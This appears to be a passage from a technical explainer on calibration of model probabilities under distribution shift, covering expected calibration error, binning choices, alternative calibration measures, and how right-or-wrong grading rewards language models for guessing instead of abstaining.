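# Measuring whether a model's uncertainty is calibrated far from its training data

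## What calibration is and why it depends on where it is tested

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the events happen. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, its 70% forecasts are calibrated. Calibration matters because people act on these probabilities. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe a doctor who suggests a biopsy whenever a patient's estimated risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the estimates are too high, many men have unnecessary biopsies.

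Checking calibration is fairly easy on data that resemble the training data, because labelled examples are usually plentiful. But people then use the model on other patients, in other years, or on questions unlike any in the test. Good calibration on familiar data is only weak evidence that the model's probabilities will be calibrated in those cases.

### Stated probabilities and frequencies

For each input, a probabilistic model returns a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for every possible outcome. When the outcome is yes or no, the model only needs to return f(x), the probability that the answer for input x is yes. A classifier with several classes returns a list of probabilities that sum to one, and its confidence is the probability of the class it predicts.

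For a yes-or-no outcome Y, with 1 standing for yes, calibration means that

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every probability p that the model gives. In words: gather all the inputs that received the probability p, and the share of them with a yes should be p. Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients and gives 800 of them a 5% risk and the other 200 a 40% risk. It is calibrated if 40 of the 800 and 80 of the 200 turn out to be ill. If only 60 of the 200 are ill, the 5% is still fine but the 40% is ten points too high. Weighting each gap by its share of the patients gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, which is the expected calibration error, or ECE. (Real models give thousands of different probabilities, so in practice people sort them into bins first.)

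In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) set out three definitions of calibration for more than two classes. For example, a classifier might give a photograph 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Top-label calibration requires that, among all photographs whose top class got 0.6, the top class is right 60% of the time. Classwise calibration covers each class separately, so 30% of all photographs that got 0.3 for dog should show dogs, whichever class came first. Joint calibration is the strictest. Among photographs given exactly these three probabilities, it requires 60% cats, 30% dogs and 10% foxes. It also needs far more data, which is one reason much of the machine learning literature settles for top-label calibration.

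Calibration differs from accuracy. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) shows two networks with similar accuracy (83.8% and 83.4%), where the slightly less accurate one is clearly better calibrated.

Calibration also doesn't make the probability right for each individual. Perez-Lebel and colleagues imagine a cancer-risk model that gives a group of people a 60% risk, and 60% of them have cancer. The group could contain one subgroup in which everybody has cancer and another in which 20% do. The model would be calibrated, but its 60% would be wrong for everyone in the group. Calibration tests will not detect this error as long as the proportions of the two subgroups stay the same.

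### One forecaster, two cities

A forecaster who works in a city where it rains on 30% of days, and who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, is perfectly calibrated, though the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. If the forecaster moves to a city where it rains on 10% of days and keeps announcing 30%, the forecasts will be 20 percentage points too high.

The P in the definition is a probability over some population of inputs, here the days in one city. "This model is calibrated" is therefore an unfinished sentence until somebody names the population. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, build this into their notation by writing the distribution D as a subscript:

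ECE_D(f) = E_D[ | E_D[Y | f(X)] − f(X) | ]

The same model f has one calibration error for each D.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) construct an example in which calibration error differs widely between two domains. A language model acts as a judge, giving each of other models' answers a probability of being correct. It gives half the answers 1/4 and the other half 3/4. In one domain those probabilities are exactly right, so the calibration error is 0. In the second, the answers given 1/4 are correct three quarters of the time and the answers given 3/4 only one quarter of the time, so the calibration error is 1/2. The judge's scores have the same distribution in both domains, and half the answers are correct in both, so the scores and the overall share of correct answers would not reveal the difference in calibration.

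Van Calster and colleagues describe a real example from medicine, a model for predicting death in hospital from COVID-19 that researchers checked on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Overall, there were 0.65 deaths for every death the model predicted. For a new group of patients, the 95% range for that ratio was 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model could expect anything from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly double.

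Language models behave similarly across kinds of question. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to guess the age at which a person would die and to give the probability that the guess was within a set number of years of the truth. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. For a margin of one year, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the true average was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, their average estimate was 80.5%, while the true average was 92.0%. The same models were therefore badly overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one. A test with one hard question for every two easy ones would show almost no gap between average confidence and average accuracy, but only because that mix of questions makes the two errors cancel out.

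ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found the sign of the gap changing with the type of question too, in newer models. The worst calibrated of their fifteen, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. On questions it had no way of answering, such as the colour of a particular street kiosk on a particular day, it was slightly underconfident.

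### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the relation between inputs X and outcomes Y stays fixed, because that determines how the model's probabilities can go wrong.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but P(Y | X) does not. A clinic might see a different mix of patients, for example, while the same symptoms still carry the same risk. This can break calibration. In the cancer example, the 60% group was calibrated because its two subgroups, with risks of 100% and 20%, were equally large. At a second hospital where the 20% subgroup makes up three quarters of the group, only 40% of the group have cancer, even though no individual's risk has changed.

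Covariate shift does not always harm calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves that a stated probability keeps its meaning under covariate shift if and only if the inputs that receive it have the same average true risk in both populations. In the paper's example, inputs are centred on −0.5 in training and +0.5 in use, and the model's probability and the true probability are both symmetric around zero. The two populations are mirror images, so the calibration error does not change. A model that gave every input its exact true probability would stay calibrated under any covariate shift, because any mix of people who each have a true risk of 60% has an average risk of 60%. Real models, however, give the same probability to inputs with different true risks, and calibration on the training population does not constrain their outputs in regions where that population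 has no members.

Under label shift, by contrast, outcomes become more or less common while P(X | Y) stays fixed. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a pandemic, which changes how many people are ill but not the symptoms the disease causes. Even a model that gave correct probabilities before the shift becomes miscalibrated after it. Suppose 10% of patients used to have the disease, and the model correctly gave one patient a 50% probability of having it based on their symptoms. Then an outbreak raises the share to 30%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) uses Bayes' rule to correct the probabilities, multiplying each outcome's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescaling so that they sum to 1. Illness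 gets a factor of 3 and health a factor of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so the probability that a patient with the same symptoms is ill is now 79%.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines concept shift as a change in P(Y | X) itself. Label shift usually changes P(Y | X) too, but by a known formula. Concept shift generally follows no such formula, and the same input means something different than before.

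Real shifts seldom involve only one kind of change. EuroSCORE is a model that predicts death after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues report its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted 5.6% mortality on average, while actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, while actual mortality was 2.8%. Patients were older by then, which is a change in the inputs. Anaesthesia and surgery had also improved, so a patient with the same recorded characteristics probably ran a lower risk, which is a change in the concept. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, so monitoring only the ranking would have missed the drift.

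### How an average hides a bad region

Even on a single population, a calibration error can look excellent while the model fails badly somewhere inside it. The arithmetic is short. Let R be a region of inputs that holds a fraction ε of the test data. At any stated probability p, the gap between the observed frequency and p is a weighted average of the gap inside R and the gap outside it. The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so averaging over all p gives

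ECE(all) ≤ (1 − ε) · ECE(outside R) + ε · ECE(inside R).

A region with a fraction ε of the data adds at most ε to the average calibration error, however wrong the model is there, because the gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. For example, if a region has 1% of the data and the model is 99% confident there but right only 10% of the time, the region adds at most 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.0089.

A value of 0.0089 is very small by the standards of the field. On the life-expectancy questions, the five reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested had calibration errors between 0.025 and 0.063, and adding 0.0089 to one of those errors would hardly change how a reader saw it.

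A badly calibrated region can also add nothing to the overall calibration error. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence on all 10,000 test inputs. It answers 10 of the 100 inputs in the bad region correctly, and 9,890 of the 9,900 elsewhere. That makes 9,900 right answers in 10,000, or 99%, so the calibration error is zero. Slight underconfidence on most of the data has cancelled severe overconfidence in the bad region. But if the model's users then draw all their inputs from that region, the calibration error is 0.89.

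### Two sources of uncertainty

Ideally, a model would become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. This ideal rests on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty, which Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) explain for physicists in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, so more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. The line between them depends partly on the model. A die roll is random to anyone who does not track the die's motion but predictable in principle to someone who does. Radioactive decay, on the standard account of quantum mechanics, stays random no matter how much anyone knows.

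If several candidate models all fit the training data, the variance of a prediction splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the candidates' own variances (aleatoric) + variance of the candidates' mean predictions (epistemic)

If every candidate gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, all of it aleatoric. If half the candidates give another coin a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the average is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but only 0.09 is aleatoric and the other 0.16 is disagreement between candidates. A calibration test treats the two coins alike because both forecasts are 50%.

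In the Bayesian version, the candidates are all possible settings of the model's parameters, weighted by how well each fits the data and the prior assumptions. Nobody can compute those weights exactly for a large neural network, so practitioners use approximations:

- An ensemble is a handful of networks with separate training runs, and its output is one prediction from each.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network many times with random units switched off, and outputs one prediction per run.
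- A Laplace approximation outputs a bell-shaped distribution over the network's weights, centred on their trained values. Drawing weights from it again yields a set of predictions.

Each method uses the average of its predictions as the predictive distribution and their spread as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Whether the spread grows on unfamiliar inputs depends on the method. Haußmann and colleagues note that most such methods are calibrated only when test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is where epistemic uncertainty matters least.

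### Why optimization raises the stakes

This becomes pressing when a system searches for inputs that score well. A chemist may use a program to search millions of molecules for the one with the best predicted binding to a protein, or a developer may train a language model to get high marks from a judge. The prediction and the marks are proxies, learned scores that stand in for what people want. Because a proxy can be inaccurate for some inputs, designers often measure its uncertainty as well and reject or mark down any candidate where the uncertainty is high.

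The safeguard works only if the uncertainty is right for the candidates the search finds, and a search for high scores favours regions where the proxy's scores are too high. Most of the candidates it selects could come from the region that added 0.0089 to the error on an ordinary test set.

Even without such pressure, probabilities transfer poorly between domains. Afrin and Shihab kept their judges and the answers fixed, with nothing optimizing against the judges, and applied a standard correction from one domain to another in 448 combinations of judge and domains. The judges were small open models with poor raw probabilities, yet the correction made those probabilities worse in 34% of cases. The domains had little in common that would help a correction transfer. A simple classifier could typically use the words of the questions to tell one domain from another without error.

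## Calculating expected calibration error and choosing the bins

Calculating ECE directly from its definition is rarely possible on a real test set, because a model may give each of its thousands of probabilities only once. A single answer with 83% confidence is either right or wrong, which is almost no evidence about whether 83% was the correct figure. People therefore pool predictions with similar confidence and compare averages:

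1. Collect n labelled inputs from the population of interest. For each one, record the model's confidence and whether its answer was right.
2. Divide the confidence scale into bins. The most common choice is fifteen bins of equal width, according to Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*.
3. In each bin, calculate the average confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of right answers.
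4. Take the absolute difference between the two, multiply it by the bin's share of all predictions, and add up the results.

If n_b of the n predictions fall in bin b, the estimate is

ECE ≈ Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy in b − average confidence in b |

For a yes-or-no outcome, the average probability of a yes replaces the confidence, and the share of yeses replaces the accuracy.

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with one point per bin, confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration. The model is overconfident in bins whose points lie below the diagonal and underconfident in bins whose points lie above it. ECE is the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. It helps to show the counts too, since a point far from the diagonal may represent only three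 predictions.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a model makes 200 predictions. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.62, and 52 of those are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.78, and 88 of those are right. The model is ten points overconfident on the first group and ten points underconfident on the second. A single bin from 0.6 to 0.8 has an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 140/200 = 0.70, so the ECE is 0. Splitting the bin at 0.7 raises the ECE to 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

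With unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error, as Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove. The loss can be enormous. For any set of bins, they construct a population where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also looked for hidden error in a real image classifier, which they had recalibrated and then tested on 25,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. With fifteen bins, its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02. Finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. (They used a root-mean-square version of the error, which weights large gaps more heavily, but found the same pattern with ordinary ECE.)

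A model that gives only a few distinct probabilities avoids this problem, because each value can have its own bin.

### The score of a perfectly calibrated model

Limited data also biases ECE in the opposite direction. If a bin holds 20 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model, all with a confidence of 0.8, then on average 16 will be right, but 14 or 18 would not be unusual, and either would count as a gap of 0.10. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, these chance gaps raise the score instead of canceling out across bins.

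The size of this effect is easy to estimate. With m predictions in a bin and a true accuracy of p, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/m). The average absolute size of a bell-shaped error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

average gap from noise ≈ √(2p(1−p) / (πm))

For p = 0.8 and m = 20 this is about 0.07, so if every bin is like this one, a model with no calibration error will still have an ECE of about 0.07. That is eight times the 0.0089 that the badly calibrated region added in the earlier example. With fifteen such bins, the test set has 300 predictions. Reducing the noise to 0.01 would take about 1,000 predictions per bin, or 15,000 in all.

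Sampling noise inflates ECE most on unfamiliar data, because labels there are usually scarce and accuracy is usually lower. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on both 10,000 familiar examples, where it is 95% accurate, and 300 unfamiliar ones, where it is 70% accurate. With fifteen equally full bins, its ECE would be about 0.007 on the first set and 0.08 on the second. A reader could easily mistake this twelvefold increase for a loss of calibration. Roughly half of the 0.08 comes from the smaller sample alone, and the rest appears because outcomes with a 70% chance vary more than outcomes with a 95% chance.

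Roelofs and colleagues used simulations to find how many examples it takes to distinguish a miscalibrated model from a calibrated one, allowing a 5% rate of false alarms. Detecting a calibration error of two percentage points took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, only errors above ten points were reliably detectable. These figures are for the root-mean-square calibration error and for models whose confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they are a rough guide to other cases. Estimating the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy takes far fewer examples, but overconfidence on some examples can cancel underconfidence on others.

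### Equal widths, equal counts and the monotonic sweep

Wide bins hide calibration error, while narrow bins make the estimate noisier. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size. It also depends on the model's true calibration curve, which the test is meant to estimate. Noise is usually the bigger problem with a few hundred examples, and hidden error with tens of thousands.

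The placement of the bins also matters. Accurate neural networks give most of their answers a confidence close to 1, so equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin and only a few in each of the others. Equal-mass binning sets the boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of predictions.

To compare equal-width and equal-mass bins, Roelofs and colleagues took the outputs of ten trained image classifiers and fitted one curve to how often each confidence occurred and another to the accuracy at each confidence. They then drew artificial test sets from these curves. Because the curves determined the true calibration error, they could measure how far each estimate was from it. Every binned estimator they tried was less biased with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins. The advantage was smaller for the ImageNet models, whose confidences were less bunched together.

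Equal-mass bins make familiar and unfamiliar data harder to compare, because the bin boundaries depend on the confidences in each test set. The top bin might cover 0.99 to 1 on one set and 0.9 to 1 on the other, which makes the two reliability diagrams hard to compare point by point. Also plotting both sets with the same fixed boundaries makes this comparison easier.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose the monotonic sweep, which chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then calculates the error using the previous number of bins. The idea is that a sensible model's accuracy should not fall as its confidence rises, so any fall is probably noise from bins that are too small. In a test on the ten classifiers, using the sweep identified the best of three recalibration methods seven times,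 compared with three times for the standard estimate.

In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) used the sweep on 30 open-weight language models and found that training them to follow instructions made their calibration worse. Two of the four question sets had only 504 and 421 questions, so a pattern across many models is better evidence there than any single model's score.

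The sweep is riskier under distribution shift. Roelofs and colleagues assume that differences between domains are negligible when they argue that accuracy rises with confidence, and this assumption can fail badly. In the second domain of Afrin and Shihab's example, where the judge's probabilities are reversed, accuracy falls from 0.75 in the lower of two bins to 0.25 in the upper one, so the sweep goes back to a single bin. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 0.5, so the sweep would report an error of about 0 when the true error is 1/2. On unfamiliar data, it helps to check the reliability diagram too.

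### Subtracting the noise

Another approach is to keep the bins and subtract the noise they are expected to add. This is simplest for squared gaps. Kumar and colleagues study an estimator from meteorology that replaces the squared gap in each bin with

(average confidence − accuracy)² − accuracy · (1 − accuracy) / (m − 1)

where m is again the number of predictions in the bin. In the bin of 20 predictions at 0.8, the squared gap of a perfectly calibrated model averages 0.16/20 = 0.008, and the term subtracted also averages 0.008. The expected score is therefore zero. In a single sample the result can be negative. If exactly 16 of the 20 are right, for instance, the bin scores −0.0084.

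Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to estimate a binned model's calibration error grows with the square root of the number of bins under this correction, and in proportion to the number of bins without it. The correction therefore allows finer bins with the same number of examples, but it still misses errors that cancel out within a bin. Roelofs and colleagues found that the correction was less biased than the sweep when the model was perfectly calibrated, but more biased on realistic, imperfect models. Both did better than the usual fifteen equal-width bins.

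Smoothed estimators dispense with hard boundaries. Some take a weighted average of the outcomes around each confidence level, giving nearby predictions more weight. The amount of smoothing then causes the same trouble as the number of bins. One estimator of this kind had the least bias of all in the simulations of perfectly calibrated models by Roelofs and colleagues, but by far the most on realistic ones. (The Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and its outcome, needs neither bins nor smoothing but does not measure calibration alone.)

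### A jump in the definition

Some of the trouble comes from the definition of ECE itself, which allows a tiny change in predictions to change the ECE a lot. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with two equally common inputs. The outcome is always no for the first and always yes for the second. A model that gives both a 0.5 probability of yes is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If it instead gives 0.499 to the first and 0.501 to the second, the outcome is never yes at 0.499 and always yes at 0.501, so the ECE jumps to 0.499.

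Expected calibration error depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. Suppose a model makes two predictions, one slightly below 0.5 and the other equally far above it, and only one of the two predicted events happens. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both predictions fall in the middle bin and the error is 0. With an even number, a bin boundary at 0.5 separates them and the error is close to 0.5.

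These jumps in ECE may matter little for ordinary classifiers. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) introduces a version of ECE that avoids them by smoothing the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. In initial experiments on trained image classifiers, ordinary binned ECE stayed close to the smoothed version. The 0.499/0.501 example is still useful because the model could be considered either almost perfectly calibrated or badly miscalibrated, and researchers have built different measures based on each view.

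### Measures that are testable and useful for decisions

Gopalan and Hu list four properties that a good measure of calibration error should have. A low value should mean that people can safely act on the probabilities. People should be able to estimate the measure efficiently from a sample of predictions and outcomes. It should change little when the predictions change slightly. And it should extend beyond yes-or-no outcomes. ECE has only the first property, and they knew of no measure with all four.

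*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) names two of these properties. A measure is testable if it can be reliably estimated from a finite sample, and actionable if a low value guarantees good decisions.

ECE is actionable. Suppose somebody acts whenever the probability reaches a threshold, and the loss from a mistake is between 0 and 1. Rossellini and colleagues show that treating the probabilities as correct adds at most the ECE to the average loss, compared with the best possible rule based on them. But ECE is not testable for models with a continuous range of outputs. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that if a model's outputs cover some range around 0.5, then for any estimator and any sample size there is a population on which the average estimate of the squared ECE is wrong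 by at least 0.125. The difficult populations are those where the true frequency changes sharply between neighbouring probabilities, and a test set can't rule that out unless we assume the frequency varies smoothly.

**Distance from calibration** treats the 0.499/0.501 model as nearly perfect. It is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated:

dCE(f) = min over calibrated g of E| g(X) − f(X) |

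The distance from calibration is at most 0.001 in the two-input example, since moving both predictions to 0.5 would make them calibrated. From a sample of n points, we can estimate it with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. However, Rossellini and colleagues show that it is not actionable. To illustrate their counterexample, suppose an airline cancels flights when the forecast chance of severe weather is at least 75%. Severe weather occurs on three quarters of days, and the forecast is 0.749 on each of those days and 0.751 on every clear day. The distance from calibration is again at most 0.001, but the airline flies in every storm and cancels on every clear day.

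**Cutoff calibration error** is their compromise. For any range of probabilities, count the predictions in the range that came true, subtract the number the model predicted would come true, and divide by the size of the whole test set. The cutoff error is the largest absolute result over all possible ranges:

cutoff(f) = max over intervals I of | E[ (Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) in I} ] |

where 1{…} is 1 if the prediction falls in the interval and 0 otherwise. For the 200 predictions above, the range from 0.6 to 0.7 contains 52 right answers when the model predicted 62, so the cutoff error is 10/200 = 0.05. Nobody has to choose bins, because the search covers every interval. In the airline example the cutoff error is about 0.19, so it detects the problem.

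Rossellini and colleagues prove that a low cutoff error limits how much worse threshold decisions can be than those of any rule that never becomes less willing to act as the stated probability rises. They also prove that, with 95% probability, the estimated cutoff error is within about 22/√n of the true value. That bound holds for any population, but it is too loose to help with small test sets, since guaranteeing an estimate within 0.1 of the true value would take roughly 50,000 examples. In practice, simulating a calibrated model on the same test set is more informative.

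Comparing only with rules that rise steadily is also a restriction. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers swap regret, the most a decision-maker could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another. An earlier measure, calibration decision loss, is the largest swap regret that anyone could suffer by trusting the probabilities, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is actionable by construction, but calculating it directly from a sample does not give a usable estimate. In the paper's example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and the forecasts are exactly right. The loss on the sample is still at least 1/9, however large the sample, because each forecast occurs only once and a rule chosen in hindsight can match each one to its outcome.

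Their alternative from May 2026, **soft-binned calibration decision loss**, has three steps:

1. Choose a number m and round each prediction up or down at random to a neighbouring multiple of 1/m, with odds that keep its average unchanged. Let π_j be the share of predictions that end up at j/m, and q_j the share of yeses among them.
2. For each pair of neighbouring grid points, imagine a decision threshold between them. Add up how far the true frequencies lie on the wrong side of it, and keep the worst case:

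   SCDL_m = max over i of [ Σ_{j ≤ i} π_j (q_j − (i+1)/m)₊ + Σ_{j > i} π_j (i/m − q_j)₊ ]

   where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.
3. Do this for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on. The final score is the smallest value of max(SCDL_m, 1/m).

The third step makes the bins finer when the error is small and coarser when it is large. The guarantee requires decision-makers to round the forecasts in the same way before acting on them. If they do, and the score is at most α, their swap regret is at most 4α.

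The new measure's estimation error shrinks like 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, while that of binned ECE shrinks like n^(−1/3). With a hundred times as much data, the new measure's error falls about tenfold and binned ECE's falls less than fivefold. In the experiments of Bairaktari and colleagues, the new measure varied least from sample to sample in most settings. It also continued to track swap regret in cases where cutoff error did not.

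### Scores that don't reward vague forecasts

Noise can also distort comparisons between models, giving the better-informed of two perfectly calibrated forecasters a worse ECE. Suppose again that true probabilities lie evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and that two forecasters each make 300 forecasts. One gives the exact probability every time, and the other always says 0.5. With fifteen equal-width bins, the first forecaster's predictions are spread over five bins of about 60, so noise alone gives an ECE of about 0.05. The second forecaster's predictions all fall in one bin, which averages out more of the noise and gives an ECE of about 0.02.

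Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, call a measure truthful if its expected value on a sample is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. They show that ECE is not truthful, and that a slightly miscalibrated forecaster who always says 0.5 + ε can score better than one who reports the true probabilities. This is a serious problem for tests on unfamiliar data, because if one method makes a model give a constant probability and another keeps its probabilities informative, the first will get the better ECE on a small test set.

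The remedy is surprisingly simple. If outcomes are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, however they are grouped. So if the score adds up squared totals without dividing by the size of each bin, a forecaster cannot reduce the noise by moving predictions between bins. Equal-mass bins with squared gaps meet this condition, because all the bins have the same size (ties have to be broken at random). For k bins and T predictions with true probabilities p_t, any calibrated forecaster then has the same expected score:

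(k / T²) · Σ_t p_t (1 − p_t)

With 15 bins and 300 predictions at 0.8, this is 0.008, the same noise term as before.

Hartline and colleagues also propose a version that needs no choice of bins. It splits the predictions at a random point between 0 and 1, squares the total difference between predictions and outcomes on each side, adds the two squares, divides by T² and averages over all split points. Two bins at a time are enough because the split point ranges over the whole scale. The score is truthful, and small changes in the predictions change it only slightly.

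### rankECE

The newest of these measures, from September 2026, returns to estimating ECE itself. Chatterjee and Barber sort the predictions from lowest to highest and multiply each one's error by its neighbour's:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i)(y_{i+1} − f_{i+1})

Here f_i is the i-th lowest prediction and y_i is its outcome, 0 or 1. Neighbouring predictions have nearly the same probability but separate outcomes. If the model is calibrated, the two errors are independent and average zero, so their product also averages zero. If the model is ten percentage points too high in that part of the scale, both errors average −0.1 and the product averages 0.01, the squared calibration error. The score requires no bins, and its expected value is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

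Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected score is never above the squared ECE, and is at most slightly below it unless the calibration curve is very jagged. They tested the score on four sentiment classifiers with samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews, using an estimate from 50,000 reviews as the reference. The score was closer to the reference than binned ECE was for all four classifiers. Binned ECE with ten bins worked well for two of them but not for the other two. With one bin for every 20 predictions, binned ECE stayed too high even as the sample grew, because each bin remained as noisy as before.

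But rankECE still needs data. It comes with a test of perfect calibration, and for 300 predictions with confidence near 0.8, the score has to exceed about 0.015 to be significant at the 5% level. A model would have to be about 12 points off on every prediction to fail the test even half the time. This is close to the limit of about ten points that Roelofs and colleagues found for samples under 500. Because rankECE estimates ECE, it jumps, as ECE does, when two predictions of 0.5 become 0.499 and 0.501.

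### What to report

A calibration score is hard to interpret without knowing the estimator, the number and type of bins, and the number of labelled examples. A paper that makes a claim about unfamiliar data should give all of these separately for the familiar and unfamiliar test sets. The form of the error also matters. Roelofs and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues mostly use the root-mean-square version, while rankECE is on a squared scale, where an average gap of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and makes the model look much better calibrated.

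The score also needs an interval, which usually comes from the bootstrap. This involves drawing n examples from the test set with replacement, recalculating the score, and repeating. Kumar and colleagues used 1,000 repeats to get 90% intervals. With small samples, a bootstrap interval for ECE can mislead because each resample adds noise to the noise already in the data. For a perfectly calibrated model with 20 predictions per bin, the original score averages 0.07 and the resampled scores average about 0.10. The interval will almost never include zero, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of miscalibration.

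The score that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same test set is a better benchmark than zero. To estimate it, we can keep the model's confidences, replace each real result with a simulated one that is right with a probability equal to the confidence, and recalculate the score with the same bins, repeating this a thousand times. For 300 predictions near 0.8 in fifteen equal bins, the simulated scores average about 0.07, and one in twenty is above 0.094. An ECE of 0.09 on such a test set is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. An ECE of 0.05 is not evidence of unusually good calibration either, since a perfectly calibrated model would usually score higher.

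## Proper scoring rules and what accuracy leaves out

Suppose three forecasters work in a city where it rains on 30% of days. The constant forecaster, introduced earlier, announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The careful forecaster announces 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The blunt forecaster announces 100% whenever the careful one announces 90%, and 0% on all other days.

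The constant forecaster and the careful one both have a calibration error of 0, although only the careful one's forecasts help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Accuracy does not account for overconfidence. If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of rain, the careful and blunt forecasters are both right on 90% of days, even though the blunt one is certain every time. To tell all three apart, we need a score that depends on both the stated probabilities and how well they separate wet days from dry ones.

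### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Accuracy has a worse problem when the model can decline to answer. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason language models keep making things up. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A right-or-wrong test would have scored each of those answers 0, the same as "I don't know".

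Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

Accuracy scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. This matters most on unfamiliar questions, where a model has more reason to abstain. If its best guess is right on 20 of 100 such questions, answering all of them scores 20 points and produces 80 false statements. The same model would score 0 if it abstained on all 100.

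The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Choose a threshold t, and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and that simplifies to p > t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) At t = 0.75, each of the 20% guesses now loses 2.2 points on average.

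Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold t in the instructions so that models can adjust to it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that when Kalai's group tried this on four frontier models, the models abstained more as t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored better by never answering. Moon also tested twelve checkpoints of small open models, which abstained on 20% of questions on average at t = 0.75. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%, but with that line in place, they abstained slightly less often when t was raised from 0.5 to 0.9. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is comparing its chance of being right with the threshold.

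### Scores that make honesty the best policy

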